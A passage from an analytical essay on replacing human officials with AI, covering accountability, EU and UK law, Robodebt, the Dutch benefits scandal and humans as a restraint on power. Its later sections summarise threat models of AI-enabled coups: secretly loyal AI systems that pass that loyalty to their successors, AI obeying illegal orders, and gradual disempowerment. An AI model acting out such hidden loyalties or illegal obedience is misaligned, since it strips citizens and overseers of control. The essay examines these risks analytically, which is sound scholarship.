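Lindblom thought the United States Congress worked in much the same way. It had no formal way to match revenue to spending, and the committees that authorised programmes were largely independent of those that funded them. Yet Congress knew when it was running a deficit. Lindblom argued that deficits were not random and probably reflected members' attitudes to fiscal policy and the pressures on them. He offered this as an interpretation of familiar facts.

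Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* attributes to Lindblom the bolder claim that decisions involving many independent organisations are more rational, balanced and legitimate than those of a centrally led system. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because people with no organisation to represent them have little part in how the organisations adjust to one another.

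A capable machine would weaken one of Lindblom's arguments. The federal budget document of his day ran to 2,000 pages, plus many thousands of pages of committee hearings, and he doubted that any person or committee could master it all. Software can now read all of it, but comparing the possible budgets is harder. If Congress can keep or cut each of 30 programmes, there are more than a billion possible budgets (2³⁰), and each extra programme doubles the number. Even a very fast machine would need shortcuts, and someone would still have to tell it how much each goal was worth.

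Separate offices can also expose one another's mistakes. The Knight essay gives the example of the Air Force proposing an expensive vanity project. The Navy also has planes, so it may have the expertise to recognise the waste and a motive to tell its friends in Congress. If one system ran every office, as in one of the designs that Bullock and colleagues describe, no rival would have a reason to object.

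### Rules that people can use

People outside government can also plan around rules they know in advance and, if a decision goes against them, argue that the agency broke one. Danzig notes that markets are supposed to fluctuate with the weather, whereas an official whose decisions did the same would be guilty of misconduct. Officials must also base their decisions on a visible record. This can exclude facts that matter to a just result, but it lets an applicant see what she has to answer.

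A woman looks after her disabled father and receives a carer's allowance of $90 a week. A published rule lets her earn up to $200 a week without losing it. She earns $180 in a shop, and her manager offers her an extra shift for $50. That would take her to $230, so she would gain $50 and lose $90. She asks for a shorter shift worth $20 instead.

Now suppose the agency replaces the limit with software that estimates how much each carer needs the money. The software is more accurate than the old rule, which paid some carers who had large savings and refused others who had high rents. But the agency has not said what the software takes into account, so the carer can no longer tell whether the $50 shift will cost her that week's allowance. Financially, the shift is worth taking only if the chance of losing the allowance is below five in nine, and she cannot estimate that chance.

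If she does lose the allowance, even a legal right to contest the decision may not help her much. Under the old rule, the dispute would have been about whether she earned more than $200, and her payslips would have settled it. Now she has to show that a usually accurate system is wrong about her, without knowing what it considered. She may be more likely than before to get the correct decision, but she is less able to prepare for it or dispute it.

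Narayanan considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of algorithmic harm, particularly where agencies have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021. These systems often relied on flawed data, so these cases are weak evidence of what people would lose under an accurate system. But they show why citizens might want to check an agency's claim that its software is accurate.

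Published rules would still fail in unforeseen cases, as the payslip rule did. Narayanan describes how Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook content moderator, found a picture of a white family with a Black child and a caption implying that the child was a pet. She thought it was plainly racist but could not persuade her manager to take it down. Apparently no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. An agency could give a machine some discretion, as it does front-line staff, provided the machine had to state its reason for departing from a rule. People could then dispute that reason and rely on it in later cases.

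### Machines as junior officials

Danzig asked in 2022 why bureaucracies should use people at all if machines could match human abilities. Part of his answer was that bureaucracies are the most likely tools for controlling the machines.

Engineers usually test a machine against a specification before they accept it. After that, they mainly check for wear and poor maintenance, because they expect it to keep performing as it did in the tests. Danzig argues that this is not enough for intelligent machines, which may change over time and will meet situations that nobody fully predicted. Organisations already employ similar deciders, such as junior officials and soldiers, who are also hard to read and change with experience. They have to pass training and tests, but their superiors give them wider powers mainly because of how they perform on the job.

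A benefits agency could treat its software the same way. It might start the software on probation, letting it approve simple renewals while an auditor checked one decision in ten. If the software did well for six months, the agency could let it approve new claims, and later refuse them. If the audits found a series of errors, the agency would take those powers back. It would keep reviewing the records as long as it used the software because, in Danzig's view, approval of the software should never be final.

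The comparison is imperfect. An official who has performed well for ten years will probably be much the same next year, but a developer can replace a model overnight. The old version's record is poor evidence about the new one, so probation would have to start again. On the other hand, copies of the same version share the same training, so an agency could learn about thousands of them by auditing a few. Danzig worries most about speed, because armies had centuries to work out how to manage soldiers and governments will have much less time to do the same for machines.

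Danzig also claimed that machines only find correlations and that only humans have insight into causes. A system can predict rain from a falling barometer without any information about what causes either. His main example was the deep learning of the time. A program could label a picture as a cat, but the only explanation available was that "cat" had the highest probability.

That claim is now dated. Language models can suggest a cause for a surprising result, propose an experiment to test it and explain their answers in plain language. They are still statistical models, and people disagree about whether they understand what they write. But an agency can no longer assume that a task is beyond a machine because it involves causes. Danzig's case for probation does not depend on the claim, because it requires only that machines are hard to interpret and may behave differently in new conditions.

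### Whether the rules need human officials

Machines that can use language might also run the bureaucracy. They could draft the carer's earnings rule, publish it, apply it and cite it when explaining each refusal. The Knight essay accepts that language models are good at explaining how a general goal applies to a situation its drafters never anticipated. It also predicts that they will be good at translating between offices that use different jargon. Such differences are a serious enough problem that the American military has a programme to standardise its terms.

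In one respect, a machine would be easier to hold to a rule than a person. If the carer suspects that the software refused her for some reason other than her earnings, an auditor can run her file again with earnings of $199 and then $201, changing nothing else. If she is refused both times, something other than the limit is responsible. The auditor would need to repeat the test many times, since a model may answer differently when someone rewords the question. The test wouldn't work on an official, who would remember the file. Narayanan also notes that developers and agencies resist appeals partly because people are needed to handle them, and appeals might be cheap if machines handled them instead.

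Mutual adjustment might also survive. A legislature could instruct one system to argue for immediate relief and another to argue for economic growth, and let them bargain over each project. Their instructions would have to differ, because copies with identical aims would have nothing to bargain over. Someone would also have to decide how much bargaining power each system had, and that decision would largely determine how much growth was given up for relief.

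The Knight essay rejects the idea of a bureaucracy without people, partly because statistical models are weak in rare cases. It predicts that any AI descended from current technology will share this weakness, whereas human officials can use an unforeseen case to refine their understanding of the policy. That would be a good reason for agencies to keep some human officials, but it depends on how well machines perform, and tests could show that it no longer holds.

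The argument about trade-offs does not by itself show that a person must decide. Human officials have no common measure for relief and growth either, yet they choose between them, and a machine could too. The argument would also need to show that only a person can have the authority to make the choice, or that only a person can answer for it afterwards. Raso and Adelmant maintain that bureaucracies are ineffective without people. The need for rules does not establish this, because it is a reason to keep the bureaucracy but not, by itself, the caseworker.

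## The case for humans as the ones who answer for decisions

A person refused benefits by an agency's software may accept that it is right 99 times in 100 and still want to know who refused her and who can reconsider. A November 2026 opinion piece in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argues that a named person should answer for the outcome of the most important decisions, however good the system becomes, because a system can give advice but nobody can hold it responsible.

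Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, change it if it proves wrong, and face consequences for it. Machines can already help to explain and correct decisions. A language model can write reasons for refusing a claim, though they may not be the reasons the claim was refused, and software can reassess the claim when a missing document arrives. It is harder to see how software could face consequences, since it has no salary or reputation to lose.

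The case for human decision-makers often combines three claims: that institutions can hold only humans to account, that only humans can legitimately judge humans, and that people accept human decisions more readily. Experiments can test the third claim, but they cannot determine what accountability or legitimacy requires.

### Whether a machine can bear consequences

Schmitz and Bryson base their argument about accountability on how punishment works. An official who fears losing her job or her liberty will still fear it next year, and her employer cannot switch that fear off. Developers can build software that responds to penalties, but a developer, operator or intruder could remove that response or erase the memory of a penalty almost at once. An institution therefore cannot rely on a machine's aversion to punishment as it relies on an official's. The argument does not depend on whether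 machines can suffer.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that society could censure software agents by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are ordinary security measures, and that calling them accountability is like swatting a fly and claiming to have held it responsible.

Correcting an agency's software can still be very useful. If the software wrongly refuses carers, one correction fixes every copy, whereas disciplining one official may leave forty colleagues making the same mistake. The argument for human accountability shows that someone other than the software needs a reason to look for the fault, because the software loses nothing if the fault goes unnoticed. It does not show that an agency run by machines would make worse decisions.

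Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which people mistakenly treat a machine as responsible, so that in practice nobody is. Under their remedy, some human must be responsible for every outcome and have both the freedom to decide and something to lose, but a person need not approve each decision. Humans must also be able to verify that the system works, since it would be unfair to blame them for results they cannot check.

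People can often verify a result without understanding how the software produced it. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of a system that highlights where two documents disagree, which a reader can check by looking at both. Predictions are harder to verify, because when a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A clerk therefore cannot tell from one file whether the refusal was right. The bank could test the predictions by lending to some applicants whom the software would refuse and recording how many repay. Only someone who sees those results could fairly answer for the predictions, and a manager or an auditor is more likely to see them than the clerk.

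### Whether a machine may judge a person

Schmitz and Bryson trace officials' authority back to elected leaders, so they would let software add to what officials can do but give it no part in setting the organisation's goals or choosing between contested policies. This gives humans authority over the benefits policy, but it does not obviously require a human to apply the policy to each claimant, as long as somebody answerable to elected leaders is responsible for how the software applies it.

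Schmitz and Bryson cite Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, who hold that giving reasons for a decision can itself be a moral act. An official who tells a man why the state will deport him commits herself to those reasons, and he can demand that she defend them. Software can produce the same sentences without committing anyone to them, unless an official has agreed in advance to stand behind whatever it writes.

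The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give another reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be tried for theft by other jurors, but a machine never could. The argument fits criminal trials well but many administrative decisions badly. An asylum officer with an American passport is very unlikely ever to need asylum, yet few people would say she has no right to decide asylum claims.

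### Whether people prefer human decisions

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to judge the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants considered the human proceedings fairer on the whole. The gap narrowed when the AI proceedings included a hearing and when people could understand the decision. In some comparisons, an AI court with these features seemed no less fair than a human court without them.

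The researchers also asked participants about possible reasons for the gap. Doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge would understand a party's point of view. This suggests that much of the preference for human judges rests on beliefs about performance and may fade if machines perform well.

People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. *In AI We Trust?* (Theo Araujo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 958 Dutch adults, given scenarios about health, justice and the media, often rated automated decisions as good as or better than those of human experts.

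*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, by Marie-Pierre Dargnies, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (Management Science, 2025), reports an experiment in which participants had a real stake in the decision, unlike those asked about an imaginary judge. Participants acting as workers completed tasks and then chose whether an algorithm or a participant acting as a manager would decide which of two workers to hire. They chose the manager more often. More of them chose the algorithm when told that it ignored gender, but not when given details of how it worked.

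The workers were therefore objecting partly to one feature of the algorithm, which its designers could change. But their choices do not show whether an employer ought to use a human or an algorithm. People might prefer a human because they hope to charm him, which would help charming applicants at the expense of others. Agencies have a practical reason to care whether people accept how they make decisions, since people who think a process is unfair may be less willing to cooperate with it. That reason would disappear if opinion changed, but Schmitz and Bryson's argument about punishment would be unaffected.

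### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

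The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the software proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

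If the court had accepted that only the lender made a decision, neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have had to explain the score, which the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated. The court instead ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with inadequate scores.

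The ruling depends on that factual finding, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If bank staff lent to half the applicants with low scores after looking into their circumstances, SCHUFA's score might no longer count as a decision. So the legal outcome depends partly on what humans do with a score, as well as on whether they are present.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's technology laws. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the change. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that oppose the package. The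 member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the existing article applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit claims or creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and override or stop the system. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may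 act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI part of the package to 29 June 2026. Until December 2027, therefore, a European claimant refused by software can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

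The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now let machines make most significant decisions without meeting one of the EU's three conditions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her state her case, have a human intervene and contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement, so a clerk's routine signature should not remove these duties.

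California, by contrast, banned employers in September 2026 from letting AI alone decide to fire a worker.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases many payments on what people earn each fortnight, while the tax office records what they earn in a year. When the two records disagree, a claimant may have under-reported her earnings. Before 2015, Centrelink staff who looked into a discrepancy usually sought payslips or contacted the employer to find out what she had earned each fortnight.

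The government then introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that removed most of this human checking and left claimants to explain the discrepancies themselves, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If a claimant did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software divided her annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Averaging can produce a false debt. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. He earns A$13,000 in total and reports everything correctly. Averaged over 26 fortnights, his income appears to be A$500 in each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by A$175 a fortnight and bills him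 for A$2,275 that he doesn't owe.

Centrelink had been carrying out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and at its height the new scheme started about that many each week. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and it heard from the families of people who had killed themselves.

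Robodebt is good evidence that human checking had been protecting claimants. An employee who obtained the student's payslips would have found that he earned nothing while on benefits. Even staff ordered to average everyone's income would have done less damage, because they could not have processed 20,000 cases a week.

The payslips protected the student, however, and software with access to payroll records could have checked his fortnightly earnings just as well. Australian employers now report each payday's wages to the tax office electronically. The scheme also used simple arithmetic, so its failure is weak evidence of how a capable machine would decide. A system that could reason about the law might have checked whether an annual average could establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

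Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind would not be lawful without new legislation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later found in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, which might have produced a judgment that applied to everyone, and it kept sending bills. A human set aside some claimants' debts, while other claimants with the same kind of debt paid.

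Having identifiable humans in charge also did not ensure that they bore consequences. In 2024 an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but it could not penalize those who had already left.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials still reviewed cases during the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Amnesty International's investigation, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reported that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

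An official who opened one of these files knew that the software had flagged it as suspicious, but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. If the score was high mainly because the mother was Moroccan, the official could not see that. The official could only look for something wrong with the application, and many honest applications have a missing signature or receipt.

Small mistakes had serious consequences because the authority applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a family received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €300 of its own share of the costs, the authority could demand the entire €9,000 back. It also labelled many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. Tens of thousands of families got into difficulty, and some lost their homes.

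Much of the harm did not depend on the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childcare agency they used, without establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the families had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

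The scandal shows that officials can review files, and judges can hear appeals, without protecting the people concerned. It is weaker evidence that human review is useless, because these officials did not have the reasons for the scores and worked under a rule that left them little room for mercy. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in 2017 that it had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice.

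The cabinet's resignation in 2021 is the clearest case of leaders bearing consequences for an administrative failure, but it came years after the payments stopped. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the election and he stayed in office. Voters knew about the scandal, so this may be how democratic accountability should work, but it did little for families who had needed someone to reconsider their cases in 2014.

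### Blame without control

An organisation can also use a person's presence to protect itself. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest the automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

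A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg correctly, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a system that rarely required intervention, and she had not chosen its design.

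Office work can put people in the same position. The piece in The National imagines a caseworker who accepts one sound recommendation after another and gradually reads the notes less closely. One day the software follows the policy and recommends refusing a man who missed a deadline because he was in hospital, and she accepts. Accepting takes seconds, while overriding means questioning the reasoning and defending a different decision. If her manager expects forty files a day, her signature is on the refusal, but much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the target.

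Schmitz and Bryson's conditions would rule out using a reviewer as a moral crumple zone. They require that a person both fear punishment and have the freedom to decide, and a reviewer in this position has only the fear. An agency could check for that freedom in practice. A reviewer lacks it if she cannot see the evidence behind a recommendation or needs a supervisor's permission to reject it.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to do what the policies require. Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors support this in some settings. The requirement then gives false reassurance. Officials can answer complaints about a flawed system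 by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so adopt software they could not otherwise defend. The requirement also shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the front-line worker.

The Dutch risk model illustrates the concern, since the authority could truthfully say that officials reviewed the files the model selected. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to review the plan. Green objects to untested oversight, so his argument would not rule out a reviewer who demonstrably improved decisions.

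Crootof, Kaminski and Price share the concern about adding humans carelessly, but they take no position on whether people should be involved in general. They advise lawmakers to specify what the human is for, to avoid the "MABA-MABA trap" of assuming that a human and a machine will combine their strengths. They distinguish nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, keeping things running in an emergency, justifying the outcome, protecting the dignity of those affected, accepting responsibility and slowing the process down.

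These roles need different working conditions. A caseworker who corrects errors needs to see the evidence and know where the software tends to go wrong. One who protects a claimant's dignity needs time to listen, even if she rarely changes the result. One who accepts responsibility for a decision needs the power to stop it. An agency that gives one person all three jobs and five minutes for each case can satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop, but it will probably get none of the jobs done properly.

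### Responsibility without a person in each decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them justifies one. The grounds are that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it, that the state should treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm others besides the person concerned.

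Accuracy cannot justify a right to a human decision in every case. *Refugee Roulette* shows that an asylum applicant's chances depended heavily on which human decided. Taking part and hearing reasons matter, but many human decisions involve no meeting and only a standard letter, and software could accept a written statement and respond to each point. Human officials also generalise from one claimant to another, as when they suspected everyone who used the same childcare agency. Harm to other people is a reason to regulate or prohibit some systems, whoever signs the decisions.

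Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration ordinarily means that predicted chances match what happens, so about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk of default do default. Under his proposal, a claimant could challenge the quality of the system, such as its data or its error rate for people like her, which may help her more than having an official reread the same score.

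Responsibility could then rest with the organisation that uses the machine. It would pay for the harm its decisions caused, outside auditors would test the system, and anyone refused could appeal to a person. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that a reviewer may lack the information, time or support to challenge a system. It therefore puts more weight on audit trails, clear lines of authority, and officials with the power to suspend the system and accept responsibility when it fails.

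Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and caseworkers spend ten minutes approving each one. The approvals take about 16,700 hours. If the agency drops them and 5% of claimants appeal, caseworkers could use the same hours to spend three hours and 20 minutes reconsidering each appealed case, 20 times as long as they spent on each approval.

Appeals alone would not help people who never appeal. If 2,000 decisions are wrong and a quarter of the people affected appeal, 1,500 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. Many Robodebt claimants paid debts they did not owe because they no longer had their payslips or assumed that the government must be right. The agency would therefore also need to audit a random sample of all decisions, whether or not anyone had appealed. When an appeal exposed a fault in the system, the agency would have to reopen every case with the same fault. The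 tribunal's rulings against income averaging would have ended Robodebt years earlier if the government had been under that duty and obeyed it.

Liability also works differently in government. A private company that pays compensation loses profits, which gives its owners a reason to prevent mistakes. When a public agency pays, the money comes from taxpayers, including some of the people it harmed. Schmitz and Bryson accept that accountability may sometimes rest with a legal entity instead of a person, but a penalty on an agency deters mistakes only if someone inside the agency minds it. A named official who answers for the whole system could lose her post over a high error rate, and she would have far more power to reduce it than a caseworker. The rules would have to allow penalties after she left office, which they did not for some of the officials behind Robodebt.

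Even a fair appeal comes after the decision. A court can order an agency to repay a benefit with interest, but it cannot easily restore a family's home after an eviction or undo what happens to someone after deportation. The agency could wait to carry out such decisions until the appeal is over, or require a person to approve them first. Approval would protect people only if the person approving could see the evidence and had the time and authority to refuse.

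## The case for humans as a restraint on those in power

An official with the authority to refuse can reject her superiors' orders as well as a machine's mistakes. Suppose a minister orders a benefits agency to stop paying everyone in a town that voted for the opposition. Software built to follow the minister's instructions would stop the payments immediately. Human staff might ask for the order in writing, deliberately lose it, tell a journalist or refuse outright. Some would act from conscience, and others from fear of prosecution by the next government.

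Bureaucracies try to suppress idiosyncrasy in their officials, but some scholars think a certain amount is worth keeping. A ruler who depends on many people has to bargain for their cooperation, and they will refuse to do some things whatever the ruler offers. This argument would still apply if machines made every routine decision better than people, and it becomes more pressing as machines improve, because a ruler then needs fewer people.

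### What a coup needs from other people

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Someone who plans to seize power must win over enough of these people, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm.

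Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 90%. If 100 copies of one AI model replace those 100 people, they will probably all react alike, so the plotters face something closer to a single 2% risk than to 100 separate ones.

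Forethought describes three ways in which AI could give plotters the help they now need from people. The simplest is an AI workforce openly loyal to its leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and their developers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders.

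The loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, until some of them were running an army's weapons. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack into the army's machines, and then they would hardly need anyone else's help.

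AI could also protect the new ruler. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

These scenarios involve AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Most also require governments and armies to put such systems in important posts. Forethought expects strong pressure to make government AI obey the law, but fears that leaders will push against this and that a war or other crisis will weaken scrutiny. The American government already uses AI widely. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses in April 2026, half of them in operation or on trial. That figure does not show how many of the systems replaced an official who could have refused an order.

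### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence over governments without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If machines take over these roles one at a time, each replacement may look sensible, but together the replacements would remove much of the reason to keep people satisfied. People could still vote, but institutions would have less to lose by ignoring them.

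Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 90% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves earnings for a year costs the government 45% of that year's revenue. If taxes on AI companies provide 90% instead, and taxes on people's work only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%, provided the machines keep working.

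Governments have reasons other than economic dependence to treat people well. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have kept their pensions in many democracies, largely because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though its democratic institutions were already strong. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more worrying for countries where those institutions are weak, or where machines weaken them while replacing workers. The argument also depends on machines continuing to replace workers for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

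Officials with consciences offer little protection against this kind of decline. They can refuse an order to cut off a town's benefits, but this decline happens without anyone giving an order. Keeping a few people in sensitive posts would therefore not be enough. Citizens would need some other source of bargaining power, such as a legal claim to part of what the machines produce.

### An elected leader with obedient machines

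The law professor Alan Rozenshtein applies the argument to the American presidency in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). Under the theory of the "unitary executive", the Constitution gives the president control over every decision of the executive branch. In practice, no president could exercise that control, because the government has nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it, quietly resist it or not know what the president wants. When Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, won the presidency in 1952, Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would give orders and nothing would happen.

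Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check every government memo against his likely wishes. A president now has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. The model could give a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit he had never heard of, and he could keep the model accurate by reviewing a few of its decisions. But when orders lose fidelity at each layer, as Dean Ball describes, some of what gets lost may be what officials were right to resist.

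A shortage of staff also limits what governments do. Legislators often write severe penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only serious cases. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an order against each person. This would make the law's effects much harsher without changing the law itself. Robodebt had already shown how quickly software can multiply a government's demands on citizens.

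Officials also tell outsiders what their superiors want to hide. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. A machine designed to protect government secrets would not speak up, so leaders might give it their most controversial work.

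Rozenshtein says existing technology is enough for much of this, but he gives no example of a president governing through such a model. His closest example is the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up in 2025, which he says used one of Meta's language models to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government. Sorting replies is a much more limited use than directing decisions, though he argues that the same technology could search employees' messages for signs of disloyalty.

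### How often people refuse

The argument depends on people refusing when it matters. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

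The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is less certain. He could not launch missiles himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, and they might have waited for radar to confirm it. Much of the detail also comes from interviews he gave years later. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education, and he believed that another officer would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on shift.

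However, Petrov doubted a machine rather than defying a ruler. A more accurate warning system would have made his doubts unnecessary, so his case is better evidence for having people check machines than for relying on officials to restrain leaders.

Forethought gives an example that fits the argument better. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

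Nixon needed only one official willing to fire the special prosecutor. If each of three officials independently has a two in three chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 30%. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard when a leader can keep asking until someone agrees, though it is a strong one when a plan needs many people at once, as a coup usually does. But the public learned from the two refusals that something was wrong. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor after the outcry, and he resigned the following August.

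Officials often obey much worse orders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander told his men in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to do it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted. Others avoided the killing once it had begun, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those ordered to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people. Fear of punishment does not explain this well, because after the war nobody could produce a case of severe punishment for such a refusal.

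A commander can do without the 20% who refuse if the other 80% are enough. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt also went on for years with human officials in charge, even though some of them warned that the authorities were acting wrongly. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard. It probably works best when an order is plainly illegal, when the plan needs many people, and when those who refuse expect others to join them. It seems to work badly when the victims are unpopular and each official does only a small part of the harm.

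### Whether officials have the right to resist

Officials who can obstruct a tyrant can also obstruct an elected government. Suppose voters elect a government that promised to double the carer's allowance, and senior officials who think the increase wasteful delay it by taking two years to design the application form. These officials are unelected, so carers cannot vote them out.

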